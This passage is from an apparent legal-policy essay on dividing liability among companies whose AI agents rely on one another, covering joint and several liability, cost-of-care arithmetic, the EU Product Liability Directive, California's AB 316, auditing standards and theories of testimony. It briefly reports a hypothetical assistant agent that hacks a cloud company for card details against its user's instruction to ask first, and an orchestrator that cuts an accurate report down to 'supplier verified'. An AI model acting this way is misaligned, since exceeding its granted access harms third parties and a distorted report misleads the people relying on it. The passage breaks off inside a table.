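Assigning percentages of blame leaves open who bears the loss when one party cannot pay. Suppose Hamilton had sued Owens as well as Key's side, and Owens could not pay his half of the $2.2 million. If each party is liable only for its own share, Hamilton never receives that $1.1 million. Under joint and several liability, Hamilton can recover everything except his own 5% from Key's side, which must then try to recover Owens's share from Owens. A compromise would divide Owens's unpaid share between Key's side and Hamilton in proportion to their blame, 45 to 5.

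| Rule | Key's side pays | Hamilton goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Own share only | $990,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $2,090,000 | $110,000 |
| Missing share divided 45 to 5 | $1,980,000 | $220,000 |

Joint and several liability also means the injured person doesn't have to argue over how liability is divided. In a Scottish case about a spinal operation, the surgeon and the hospital side agreed that they were jointly and severally liable to the patient for £2,810,118, and left a judge to divide it between them. Brodies' *Clinical negligence who is liable the consultant or the hospital* explains that the judge compared how blameworthy each had been and how much each had contributed to the harm. He assigned the surgeon 100% of the liability. The surgeon appealed, but the patient took no part, as the Court of Session's *Reclaiming motion by CAR against Muftah Salem Eljamel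 and NHS Tayside* (2022) records. If the surgeon had been unable to pay, the hospital side would in principle have owed the patient the whole sum, even though its share was zero.

The injured person cannot collect twice. Horton had already settled with the doctor who wrote the wrong prescription. Mr Justice Keith noted that if her damages came to less than the doctor had paid her, she would get nothing more from Lloyds.

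Joint and several liability can be hard on a party that did little wrong. A company that charges ten pence for an answer might have to pay for an injured child's lifetime of care because the robotaxi company that relied on the answer went bankrupt. However, if each company owed only its own share, a large company could move its riskiest work into a small one with no assets, and the child would bear most of the loss. Companies can insist that their partners carry insurance, but the child has no say in which companies deal with each other. Joint and several liability is therefore the better rule for physical injuries. It is harder to justify when a business loses money, because the business chose the research company and could have asked whether it was insured.

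### What care from both sides is worth

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case in which one party could have caught the others' mistake. The Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947) concerned the *Anna C*, a barge full of flour in New York Harbor. A tug's deckhand and a harbor master from another company, the Grace Line, adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a pier. The ropes gave way, the barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse.

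Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it with no one aboard. He reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was busy, the January days were short and hurried workers were likely to make mistakes.

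The owner still recovered all the damage from the collision, because a man aboard could not have prevented it. The loss from the sinking was different, and the court divided it equally between the owner, the Grace Line and the tug's owner. (The law capped what the tug's owner had to pay, so Hand warned that the Grace Line might not get back everything it paid on the tug owner's behalf.)

A court could divide the buyer's loss in the same way. Suppose a careful buyer would have limited unconfirmed payments to £20,000, but this buyer had no limit and lost £200,000. Even with that limit, the buyer would have lost the first £20,000, so the research company should pay all of it. The two sides should share only the remaining £180,000.

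Hand's formula covers one party's precautions, but the value of each side's care depends on what the other does. Suppose that a false report costs £1,000 and that 4% of reports are false. For £10 a report, the reporting side can cut that rate to 1%. For £5 a report, the relying side can run a check that catches 80% of false reports. The totals below add the cost of care to the average remaining loss.

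| Who takes care | Cost of care | Total if a false report costs £1,000 | Total if it costs £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £40 | £400 |
| Reporting side only | £10 | £20 | £110 |
| Relying side only | £5 | £13 | £85 |
| Both | £15 | £17 | £35 |

If a false report costs £1,000, the cheapest arrangement is for only the relying side to take care. After its check, the average loss from false reports is £8, and the reporting side would have to spend £10 to reduce that to £2. If a false report costs £10,000, the same £10 saves £60, so both sides should take care. With these figures, the reporting side should also take care once a false report costs more than about £1,667.

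A court that applied the formula to each side separately could get the £1,000 case wrong. If neither side had taken care, both would look careless, because the reporting side could have saved £30 by spending £10 and the relying side could have saved £32 by spending £5. But only one of them needed to act. For small payments, the sides should agree in advance who will check.

On these figures, always holding one side responsible also raises the total cost, which would be £35 if both sides took care. If the relying side bears every £10,000 loss, the reporting side has no financial reason to spend its £10, and the total is £85. If the reporting side bears every loss, the relying side skips its check, and the total is £110. Herbosch argues more generally that harm involving AI agents often depends on several parties, so a rule that makes only one of them pay leaves the others with little reason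 to be careful. He wants outsiders who are harmed to have a claim against both the developer of an agent and the business that chose to rely on it.

The example assumes that the relying side's check catches the same share of mistakes however careful the reporting side is. In practice, a careful reporter probably removes the obvious mistakes and leaves those that are harder to spot. If the check caught only 40% of the remaining mistakes, the total cost with both sides taking care would rise from £35 to £75 in the £10,000 case, which is still cheaper than any other arrangement, but only slightly.

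### Leaving the care to someone else

If two parties share every loss, each may hope that the other will prevent it. Suppose a false report costs £2,500 and the two sides always split the loss equally. Once the relying side runs its check, the reporting side could save £15 on average by spending £10 on care. This would be worthwhile overall, but the reporting side would keep only half of the saving, £7.50, so it wouldn't spend the £10.

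Comparative fault avoids this problem because the shares depend on who was careless. Suppose a court charges the loss only to a side that failed to take care, and splits it equally if both failed. A careless reporting side now expects to pay £20 if the other side runs its check and £50 if it doesn't, so it saves money by spending £10 on care. The relying side expects to lose at least £25 if it skips its check, but at most £10 if it runs it, made up of £5 for the check and up to £5 for losses that are nobody's fault. Each side therefore does better by taking care, whatever it expects of the other.

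Dividing responsibility works only if the court can tell who took care and requires the right amount of care. If companies expect judges to divide losses roughly in half whatever the evidence, the effect is the same as an equal split. A buyer's lawyer may also be able to show that the research agent never opened the register, while the buyer's own payment system kept no record of whether it ran a check. A court should not let a company benefit from lacking records it could easily have kept.

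Cost is another objection. Herbosch points out that a business could avoid harm by manually checking everything its AI agent produces, but would then lose much of the benefit of using one. Courts should therefore expect more checking when the stakes are higher, as in the example. Lawsuits are also expensive. *Key v. Hamilton* took a trial and an appeal, and nobody would spend that much to divide a £2,000 invoice. Companies that deal with each other regularly can instead write the percentages into their contracts, with a higher share for the buyer if it pays without running an agreed check.

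The results are also hard to predict, so companies and their insurers will struggle to plan for them. Dr Miller paid for 25% of the harm to Mr Prendergast, but another judge might reasonably have chosen 10% or 40%. In *Farraj*, the English case about a laboratory sample, the hospital's share fell from a third to nothing on appeal. A driver who waves another into a crash may owe nothing in Ohio, while Key bore 45% in Indiana. McLeish Orlando's *Liability Of A Defendant Who Negligently Waves A Plaintiff Through An Intersection* (2020) reports that an Ontario judge let a similar claim go to trial in 2016, relying on the British Columbia decision that had put 40% on the driver who waved.

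AI agents make prediction harder still, because few companies could give the error rates for their own agents that the £1,000 example depends on. Herbosch notes that a developer who cannot fully predict a system's behaviour cannot fully inform the people who rely on it. He therefore favours strict liability for the developers of highly complex systems, such as autonomous vehicles, with a reduction when the user was careless. He would put more of the responsibility on the user when the developer gives better information about the system's limits.

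Dividing the loss according to what reporting companies disclosed gives them a good reason to measure and disclose their agents' mistakes. A research company that tells the buyer its agent wrongly clears one fake supplier in a hundred gives the buyer what it needs to decide when a £5 telephone call to check a supplier is worth making. If the buyer then releases £200,000 to a fake supplier without making the call, a court can fairly put much of the loss on the buyer. A research company that does not disclose its error rate should bear a larger share, because the buyer could not work out how much checking its reports needed.

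## The case for holding the company that combined the agents responsible

Even under joint and several liability, the child at the bus stop would have to prove that at least one company was careless, using records that only the companies hold. On the fourth view, the child should not have to work out which agent erred. The company that combined the agents, or put the combination to use, should pay the child in full and then recover what it can from the others.

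In the altered Austin case, the robotaxi company would pay, because it hired the contractor and connected the contractor's agent to its cars. In the invoice case, the firm that sold the purchasing agent would repay the buyer if it had linked that agent to the research agent. If the buyer had linked them, it would have to try to recover its money from the research company.

The company that combines agents can test them together, which the separate suppliers usually cannot do. It can also cause harm even when every other company's agent works properly. IMDA's working group noted that an orchestrator may pick the wrong tool, run steps in the wrong order, or carry on after a critical failure without alerting anyone. The orchestrator that shortened an accurate report to "supplier verified" is another example.

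### When an agent picks its own suppliers

This view is simplest when a person chose the agents and signed contracts for them. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan considers agents that choose other agents while running. For example, company X's agent hands part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent, and no human chose that combination. She argues that such combinations strain three legal doctrines.

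Her first example is the component-parts doctrine in product liability, which deals with harm from a product that one company assembled from other companies' parts. The doctrine assumes that someone selected the parts in advance, so a court would have to decide whether company X "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

A good reply to this comes from some members of IMDA's group, who thought that giving an agent more autonomy is a design choice, and that whoever makes that choice may also accept the risk of unintended behaviour. Company X could have limited its agent to a list of approved suppliers. If the company let the agent use any supplier it found, the company chose how the parts would be selected, even though it did not select them.

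The second doctrine, *respondeat superior*, makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Srinivasan says that it requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that a chain of agents from different companies breaks the line of authority. The first claim is too strong, since employers are often liable for acts they never authorised. A bigger obstacle is that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which its employer would be liable. Company Z's agent also looks more like an outside contractor than a member of company X's staff.

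Rules on joint wrongdoers fit better in theory. But Srinivasan points out that a court cannot divide fault without a record of what the agents sent each other, and most systems do not keep one.

She suggests three ways lawmakers could allocate liability: joint and several liability, shares proportional to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. She does not choose between them. Under the presumption, a court would hold company X responsible unless the company proved otherwise. The cost of investigating would then fall on a company with access to at least some of the records.

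A presumption protects the injured person less than a rule that company X must pay first. If company X rebuts the presumption, the child has to bring a new claim against company Z, which may be abroad or bankrupt. If company X had to pay first, the companies would argue about responsibility between themselves afterwards.

The developer may also be the wrong party to hold responsible. A firm that sells orchestration software to thousands of businesses does not know which agents each customer will connect. The operator often chooses the connections, sets the approval limits and can pause the work, so in those cases the operator should be presumed responsible.

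### California closes one line of defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, created the section of the Civil Code that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so companies X, Y and Z could all lose this defence. Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact, but the wording is not limited to one company.

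AB 316 has no rule about which of the three companies pays. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* expressly allows evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Company X can therefore still point to a false report from company Z's agent, and an injured person could spend years waiting while the companies blame one another.

### The EU makes manufacturers pay first

European law comes much closer to the pay-first view. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, sets out new rules on manufacturers' strict liability, which cover even software that a company runs on its own servers and supplies over the internet. Under these rules information is not a product, so the contractor's false "No" could not itself be a defective product, but the software that produced it could be.

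A manufacturer is also liable for defects in components, including digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is the live traffic data in a navigation system. The component must be within the manufacturer's control, but it is enough that the manufacturer connected it or agreed to the connection. A television maker that presents a video app as part of its television is liable for defects in the app, even if the customer has to download it from another company's website.

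Suppose the altered Austin collision happened in an EU country that had put the directive into national law. The robotaxi company would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the driving system for its own use, and the contractor's agent would probably be a component. These articles would then matter most:

| Article | Rule | What it means for the robotaxi company |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A manufacturer is liable for a defective component within its control | It answers for a defect in the contractor's agent |
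| 12 | Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable | The child can claim the whole sum from it |
| 13 | A third party's contribution does not reduce liability | It cannot pay less because someone else also made a mistake |
| 14 | A company that has paid can pursue the others that are liable | It can try to recover money from the contractor |
| 15 | Contracts cannot limit liability to the injured person | Its disclaimers do not affect the child |

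The contractor would have a defence if the fault lay in the car's design or in the robotaxi company's instructions. It might use this defence if the car had sent an ambiguous question, as the Waymo in Austin did.

The child would still have to show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under Article 10, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the child needs to show only that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume one unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

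These rules would be harder to apply to the real Austin exchange because a human gave the answer. The directive covers digital services that form part of a product, but not services as such, and it is debatable whether a remote assistant's judgement is a digital service.

The directive also applies to companies that make, import or supply products, rather than to everyone who uses them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. But a business that subscribes to two agents and connects them might not, and an injured person would then need another claim against it, usually under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of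 the European Parliament called in October for new AI liability legislation, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation.

### The start date and national laws

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old ones continue for products placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither set covers a product launched on 9 December itself. (Hungary's law avoids the gap by covering products from that day onwards.)

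An EU directive works through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only Hungary had finished, while 13 countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Croatia and Lithuania had also adopted laws by August. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

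Other countries will be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a new product liability law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

The national laws may also differ in ways that matter for AI agents. Faegre Drinker notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, so claimants in those countries might only have to show that proof would be difficult.

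### Fault and strict liability in Singapore

IMDA's group compared fault-based and strict liability using its hypothetical case of the personal assistant agent that hacks a cloud company to get its user's card details. The user, Alice, had told the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive, but she was asleep and the class she wanted was about to fill up.

Under the fault-based system, a court would look for a careless party and might not find one. The tool that operated the browser worked as intended. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and requiring her to watch a general-purpose agent constantly would be a heavy burden. The model developer and the company that built the assistant might both have tested it and disclosed the remaining risks. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the cloud company would bear its own loss.

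Under strict liability, the cloud company could claim against any member of a defined group, such as the model developer, the system builder and the operator. The members would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Because a dispute over their shares could take a long time, the lawyers suggested that the law could name one member to pay first, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the events. They admitted that deciding who belonged in the group and who should pay first would be difficult.

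Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents. Some thought it would compensate victims and encourage companies to build better safeguards. Others pointed out that it traditionally applies to dangerous activities or to products with a limited purpose, whereas harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably. Possible compromises included capping damages, applying strict liability only to high-risk uses, and limiting how many steps away from the agent a victim could be and still claim compensation.

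The paper leaves open who should pay when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen. The EU directive's preamble puts that risk on the manufacturer, which remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But countries may let manufacturers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Finland's draft law does not allow that defence, while Germany has kept it for most products.

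### What contracts can and cannot settle

Under a pay-first rule, the companies can still agree in advance how much a supplier will repay. A contract can also make a mistake reversible. IMDA's group gives the example of a business whose agents buy goods all week but whose staff review the purchases only weekly. The business could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days.

How well this works depends on bargaining power. A small firm that builds a purchasing agent may have to accept a large model developer's standard terms, which exclude most liability. If the law then makes the small firm pay its customers first, the firm could bear the whole loss. IMDA's group expected this kind of imbalance to persist under either system of liability.

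Under Article 12 of the EU directive, a manufacturer can make a binding agreement not to seek repayment from a small company that supplies it with software. The injured person can still sue the small company. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, and that the German government thought ordinary contract law made it unnecessary.

Consumers rarely get to negotiate. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. A customer who lost money because the agent relied on a false report could not claim under the EU directive, which does not cover purely financial losses. A rule making the company that sold the agent liable would help most in cases like this, but none of these laws yet provides one.

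### How auditors divide responsibility

Auditors already have a system for combining work from several firms. Suppose a lead auditor reports on an American company's accounts, while another firm audits the company's Brazilian subsidiary. The PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with the other firm under its standard *AS 1206*. The lead auditor's report must then name the other firm and state how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets.

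Before dividing responsibility with the other firm, the lead auditor must tell that firm about the plan in writing, obtain written confirmation that it is independent and licensed, and establish that it knows the relevant rules. If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications or work, it cannot divide responsibility and must do the necessary work itself, state in its report that its opinion is limited, or withdraw.

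If the lead auditor does not divide responsibility with another firm, it must supervise that firm's work as part of its own audit. RSM's *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors* says the lead auditor must look into the other auditors' skill and independence and tell them in writing about the risks it has identified. CPA Practice Advisor (2022) describes openly divided audits as uncommon, so lead auditors usually keep responsibility for the whole audit.

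Even when the lead auditor divides responsibility, it must make sure that someone tests how the two sets of accounts fit together, including any transactions between the parent company and the subsidiary. The company behind an orchestrator should have the same duty at each handoff. It could reasonably say that a named research company checked the supplier's registration, but it should still be responsible if its own software deleted a warning.

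The auditing model would also discourage companies from letting agents choose unknown suppliers. An orchestrator that finds a research agent in a public directory and uses it immediately has not confirmed that the agent's owner is competent, so the orchestrator's company would keep full responsibility. The company could share responsibility by approving a list of suppliers in advance and having the orchestrator name the supplier with each result.

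This approach suits customers who can read the notice before they rely on the result, but it does not protect a child at a bus stop, who never sees the notice and could not act on it. AS 1206 is also a professional standard, and a court would still have to decide who pays damages. For physical injuries, the combining company should pay in full, regardless of what it has disclosed, and use the agreed division only when it seeks repayment from its suppliers.

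### When nobody combined the agents

Some agents rely on each other even when no company has combined them. When a robotaxi brakes because of a false V2X message from a passing car, neither car's maker chose the other. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer does not agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible. The taxi's maker would therefore probably not be liable for the other car's transmitter as it would be for one of the taxi's own parts. The maker would be liable only if the taxi itself was defective, perhaps because it braked too hard in response to a message it could not confirm.

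The injured van driver could also sue the maker of the car that sent the message. That claim would normally expire ten years after the car went on the market, so it would fail if the car were fifteen years old.

A compensation fund would be a better substitute for a combining company than the organisation that issues the cars' security certificates. That organisation admits every device to the network, but it does not choose which cars meet or how they respond to messages. If it had to pay for every false message, it would in effect be insuring all the traffic on the road. Under the directive, countries may set up compensation schemes for cases where no liable company can pay, preferably without public money. Makers of V2X equipment could pay into such a fund, and victims would not need to identify a combining company.

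Business agents can meet in the same way, through shared technical standards such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. Publishing the protocol does not make Google responsible for every pair of agents that use it. If a purchasing agent finds a stranger's research agent and relies on its report, the company behind the purchasing agent comes closest to having combined the two. That company is also the relying side, so the fourth view gives much the same answer as the first. If two companies' agents exchange reports as equals and each relies on the other, a presumption against the orchestrator's developer does not clearly apply to either company.

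### Would the other companies still take care?

IMDA's group worried about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. A user who expects the vendor to cover every loss may stop checking what the agent does. The EU directive partly deals with this by allowing a court to reduce compensation when the injured person was careless. The problem mainly concerns users, because a bystander usually had no chance to prevent the harm.

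The reporting side could also become careless if the combining company always pays first. How much this matters depends on how often the combining company gets its money back. In the earlier example of a false report that costs £10,000, the reporting side could spend £10 on care and prevent £60 of losses on average, even if the relying side ran its own check. It would therefore have a financial reason to take care if it expected to repay more than a sixth of the losses. If a false report costs £2,500, the same care prevents only £15 of losses, and the reporting side would have to expect to repay more than two-thirds of them. Inconsistent recovery between companies might therefore be enough to encourage care where accidents are serious, but probably not where payments are small, particularly if a contract capped what the reporting side had to repay.

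Some members of the group also objected that strict liability treats a company that invested in testing the same as one that did not. Others replied that careful companies still choose to release agents they know are unpredictable. The two companies are also not treated entirely the same, because a company with fewer accidents pays less compensation, although a single accident may bankrupt a small firm before its better record makes a difference.

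A vendor might try to avoid this responsibility by selling a purchasing agent with no suppliers attached, letting each customer click "connect" beside a research agent, and then claiming that the customer had combined them. The EU directive partly supports this claim, because recommending certain brands does not count as agreeing to a connection. The vendor loses that protection if it presents the research agent as part of its own product, so a court would need to consider both how the vendor advertised the agent and who connected it.

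## Whether an agent may trust a report by default or must check first

How the companies finally split the loss often depends on whether the relying agent should have checked the report, regardless of which company compensates the victim first. The research company should bear most of the loss if the purchasing agent was entitled to accept "supplier verified" without checking, but the buyer should bear more of it if the agent should have checked. Philosophers have argued about this question for almost three centuries under the heading of testimony, which covers anything one person tells another. Courts and legislators require checking in some situations and allow trust by default in others.

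### Reasons to believe and reasons to doubt

David Hume thought a hearer needs a reason to believe a report. He accepted that people could hardly live without testimony, and Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes his remark that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". But in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because we have found their reports usually match the facts. He also listed grounds for suspicion, such as when witnesses contradict each other, stand to gain from what they say, or speak with too much hesitation or force.

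Elizabeth Fricker defended a more practical version in *Against Gullibility* (1994). In her view, a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is honest and knows the subject, but does not have to show that people in general tell the truth. The hearer must also keep watching for signs of dishonesty or ignorance. Much of this happens without conscious effort, as when a customer notices that a salesman has dodged a question.

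Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that trust comes before experience. In 1764 he described two matching tendencies in human nature, one to tell the truth and the other to believe what people say. He argued that if we learned to trust from experience, small children would be the most suspicious people, but they are the most trusting.

C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argued that no one's experience could support so much trust. Most people have checked only a tiny share of the reports they believe against the facts, and when they do check, they usually consult another report. The buyer in the invoice example has the same difficulty, because the company register it can check consists largely of statements that companies have filed about themselves.

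Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) defends the principle that we may accept what someone presents as true if we understand it, unless we have stronger reasons not to. Burge argued that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources normally give us truths.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls Hume's side reductionist, because it derives the reliability of testimony from other sources of knowledge, and calls its opponents anti-reductionist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* includes the common objection to anti-reductionism that speakers can deceive. Hearers want information, while speakers may only want to influence them. A rational fraudster can send an intelligible invoice, so a report can be deceptive even when it is intelligible and its sender is rational.

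In everyday cases the two sides reach much the same result. Fricker would let a patient believe a doctor about medicine without investigating each remark, and Burge's default of trust gives way once there is good reason for doubt. They disagree about strangers. If a purchasing agent finds a research agent in a public directory and knows nothing else about it, Fricker would tell it not to believe the report yet, while Burge would let it believe the report until something looked wrong. The default also matters in court if nobody kept a record of what the purchasing agent knew, because the party that has to supply the missing reason will lose.

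Fricker's rule of checking first is safer for payments to strangers, because fraudsters look for anyone who trusts by default. Unlike the children in Reid's argument, a purchasing agent does not get most of its reports from people who care about it.

### Taking a speaker's word

Hume and Fricker treat a report as evidence for the hearer to assess, like smoke or a footprint. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran builds on an idea of Angus Ross to argue that telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The speaker freely takes responsibility for the truth of the statement and invites the hearer to rely on that. A hearer who accepts this invitation believes the speaker as well as the statement. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

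Boyer (2019) introduces the contrast with Antonioni's film *Blow-Up* in *La parole donnée*, a review of Moran's later book. A fashion photographer enlarges a picture he took in a park and discovers that he has photographed a murder. The photograph could be evidence in court by itself, even though he never meant to record a killing. If he told a friend that a man had died in the park, he would be giving his word, and the friend could hold him to it.

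Benjamin McMyler's *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011) argues that someone who believes a speaker can refer challenges back to that speaker. Suppose a colleague tells you that the last train leaves at nine. If someone challenges you about it, you can fairly answer, "Ask her, she told me." If you had worked out the time from an old timetable, you would have to defend your own reasoning. Similarly, a buyer whose accountant questions the payment could refer the accountant to the research company. This resembles the assumption of responsibility that the judges looked for in *Hedley Byrne*. It also gives a moral reason to hold the reporting side responsible, because a company that invites others to rely on it has agreed to answer for what it tells them.

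Jennifer Lackey objected in *Learning from Words* (2008) that an assurance does not make a statement any more likely to be true. Suppose one office worker passes gossip to another, and a third person overhears. The speaker has promised the eavesdropper nothing, yet the eavesdropper has as good a reason to believe the gossip as the intended hearer. An assurance from a completely unreliable speaker also gives the hearer no reason to believe what was said. Defenders can add that the speaker must be reliable, but then the reliability alone seems to give the hearer a reason to believe.

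Lackey seems right that a speaker's assurance doesn't by itself justify belief. Her objection is much weaker against the assurance view as an account of responsibility, because the intended hearer can complain to the speaker if the gossip turns out to be false, while an eavesdropper cannot. Similarly, American courts let a research company's customer sue over a report but usually don't let a stranger who found it in a database do so. A buyer therefore needs evidence of reliability to justify believing a report, and an assurance to justify making someone else pay for the loss if it is wrong.

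### Is an agent's report testimony or an instrument reading?

People trust a thermometer because someone calibrated it, and if it is wrong they complain to the manufacturer. An AI agent's report looks more like testimony, because it comes in sentences and the agent can answer follow-up questions. But it is far from clear that an agent can take responsibility for a statement in Moran's sense, because it has nothing to lose and no court can hold it liable.

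In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. They set that dispute aside and take a view close to reliabilism, on which a system can produce justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands them. Burge had argued in a 1998 paper on computer proofs that people can be entitled to accept a computer's output in much the same way as a person's statement, because an intelligible message is a sign of reason somewhere in its source, if only in the people who built it.

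If the report is an instrument reading, Reid's argument does not help the buyer, because a research agent has no natural inclination towards honesty. The buyer needs to know that somebody has tested the agent on the kind of question it is answering. An agent that did well on British companies may still do badly on Cypriot ones, just as a thermometer that is accurate at room temperature may fail in a furnace. Some of Hume's warning signs are also less useful, since an agent may state a false result as smoothly as a true one.

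A purchasing agent that treats another agent's report as an instrument reading does not necessarily have to check every report. Someone can test the reporting agent beforehand, as they would test an instrument. Drivers, for example, do not test a petrol pump before filling up, because inspectors have already tested it.

The company behind an agent can still vouch for the agent's answers, since it chose to sell the service, advertised those answers, and can pay if they are wrong. The tribunal in *Moffatt* took roughly this approach to Air Canada's chatbot. So a buyer deciding whether to believe an agent's output should look for evidence that the agent was tested, as it would with an instrument. If the output is wrong, the buyer should hold the company responsible as if the company had made the statement itself. With an anonymous agent in a public directory, the buyer has no evidence of testing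 and no one to refer a challenge to.

### The German principle of trust

German courts have worked out in detail when people may trust others by default. Their principle of trust, the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, began in road traffic, where a general rule forbids people to endanger or obstruct others. The University of Bonn's *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz*, a teaching text by the criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe, explains that nobody could drive under that rule alone, since another driver might always cut in. The courts therefore let drivers assume that others will behave properly unless there are particular signs that someone will not, even though experience shows that many drivers behave improperly.

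Drivers may trust other drivers to follow the rules because traffic would otherwise stop. This right does not depend on how often other drivers deserve that trust. Hume would have found this odd, because he thought trust in testimony should rest on experience of its reliability. The argument from traffic also applies to agents that divide up work.

Drivers cannot rely on the principle when the other person is visibly less able to cope with traffic, such as a child or someone very old. The situation can also give drivers reason not to rely on it. The Bundesgerichtshof (2023), Germany's highest court for civil cases, held that a driver passing a refuse lorry must slow down if they cannot leave enough room in case a worker suddenly steps out.

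A driver can also lose the right to trust others by being careless. A woman drove through a town at 85 km/h or more, where the limit was 50, and then hit and killed an elderly pedestrian just beyond the sign marking the end of the town. A Bavarian court held that only people who obey the rules themselves may trust others to do so. Puppe agrees that nobody may break a duty and count on others to prevent the damage. But the woman's speed was lawful again beyond the sign, and Puppe argues that earlier carelessness does not cancel the right to trust from then on. By this reasoning, a buyer that switched off its payment limit could not excuse itself by saying it expected the research company to catch every fake supplier. The buyer could still rely on a sound report today, though, even if it had made an unchecked payment last month.

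The principle later spread to hospitals. After a lively dispute, surgeons and anaesthetists agreed in 1964 to base their cooperation on a strict division of labour and mutual trust, according to the German anaesthetists' society (DGAI, 2002). Each doctor deals with the dangers in their own field and doesn't have to supervise the other. Each may assume that the other is handling their own field properly, unless the other is obviously unqualified or making mistakes. Hölzer, Striegel and Winter (2000), in *Rechtsverbindlichkeiten im OP-Bereich zu Beginn des neuen Millenniums*, add that a doctor must still check whether a colleague's statements are plausible.

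A breast-screening case shows where this trust stops. A woman told a radiology practice in April 2012 that her right nipple had been slightly drawn in for about a year, which can be an early sign of cancer. Her X-ray images looked normal, and the practice wrote to her that it had found nothing unusual. Two years later, doctors diagnosed breast cancer that had spread to her lymph nodes. The practice argued that it could assume her gynaecologist had investigated the nipple. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) rejected this for three reasons:

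- The practice and the gynaecologist were not working together. The invitation to the screening came from a programme that used local population records, and no doctor had referred her.
- The practice did not know whether a gynaecologist had examined her recently or looked at the nipple. A doctor cannot trust work without knowing that it took place.
- Looking for signs of breast cancer was the job of both. The principle covers only dangers that belong to one doctor's field.

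The court left in place an award of €10,000 for pain and suffering and €773.14 for financial losses, and the practice must also pay for future harm. The woman had told her gynaecologist about the nipple three months before the screening, but the gynaecologist had only felt the breast. If each side is allowed to assume that the other has looked into a problem, it could go unexamined. Similarly, two agents that each expect the other to check a supplier's bank details might both leave them unchecked.

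Sometimes the danger comes from combining two pieces of work. Hölzer, Striegel and Winter describe an eye operation in which the anaesthetist supplied pure oxygen while the surgeon used a hot instrument to seal tissue. The oxygen exploded and burned the patient's face. The Bundesgerichtshof held both doctors liable because each had to rule out the risk that their methods would be unsafe together. In the invoice case, the research agent might correctly confirm that a company exists and a bank's agent that an account is open. If neither confirms that the account belongs to the company, the buyer can still pay a fraudster even though both reports are true.

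Hölzer and colleagues also explain that trust is more limited between a senior doctor and a junior one. A surgeon who hands part of an operation to an assistant must know the assistant's qualifications, give adequate instructions and supervise the work. An orchestrator that directs its own subordinate agents resembles this surgeon, so its operator should supervise those agents more closely than a buyer needs to supervise an independent research company.

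### Relying on experts in American company law

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States usually files a registration statement describing its business and accounts. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the directors, the underwriters (the banks that help sell the shares) and others if an important statement in that filing was false. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* gives a director or underwriter a defence that varies with the source of the false statement.

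| Source of the false statement | What the director or underwriter must prove |
|---|---|
| The company itself | They investigated reasonably, and then had reasonable grounds to believe that it was true and did believe it |
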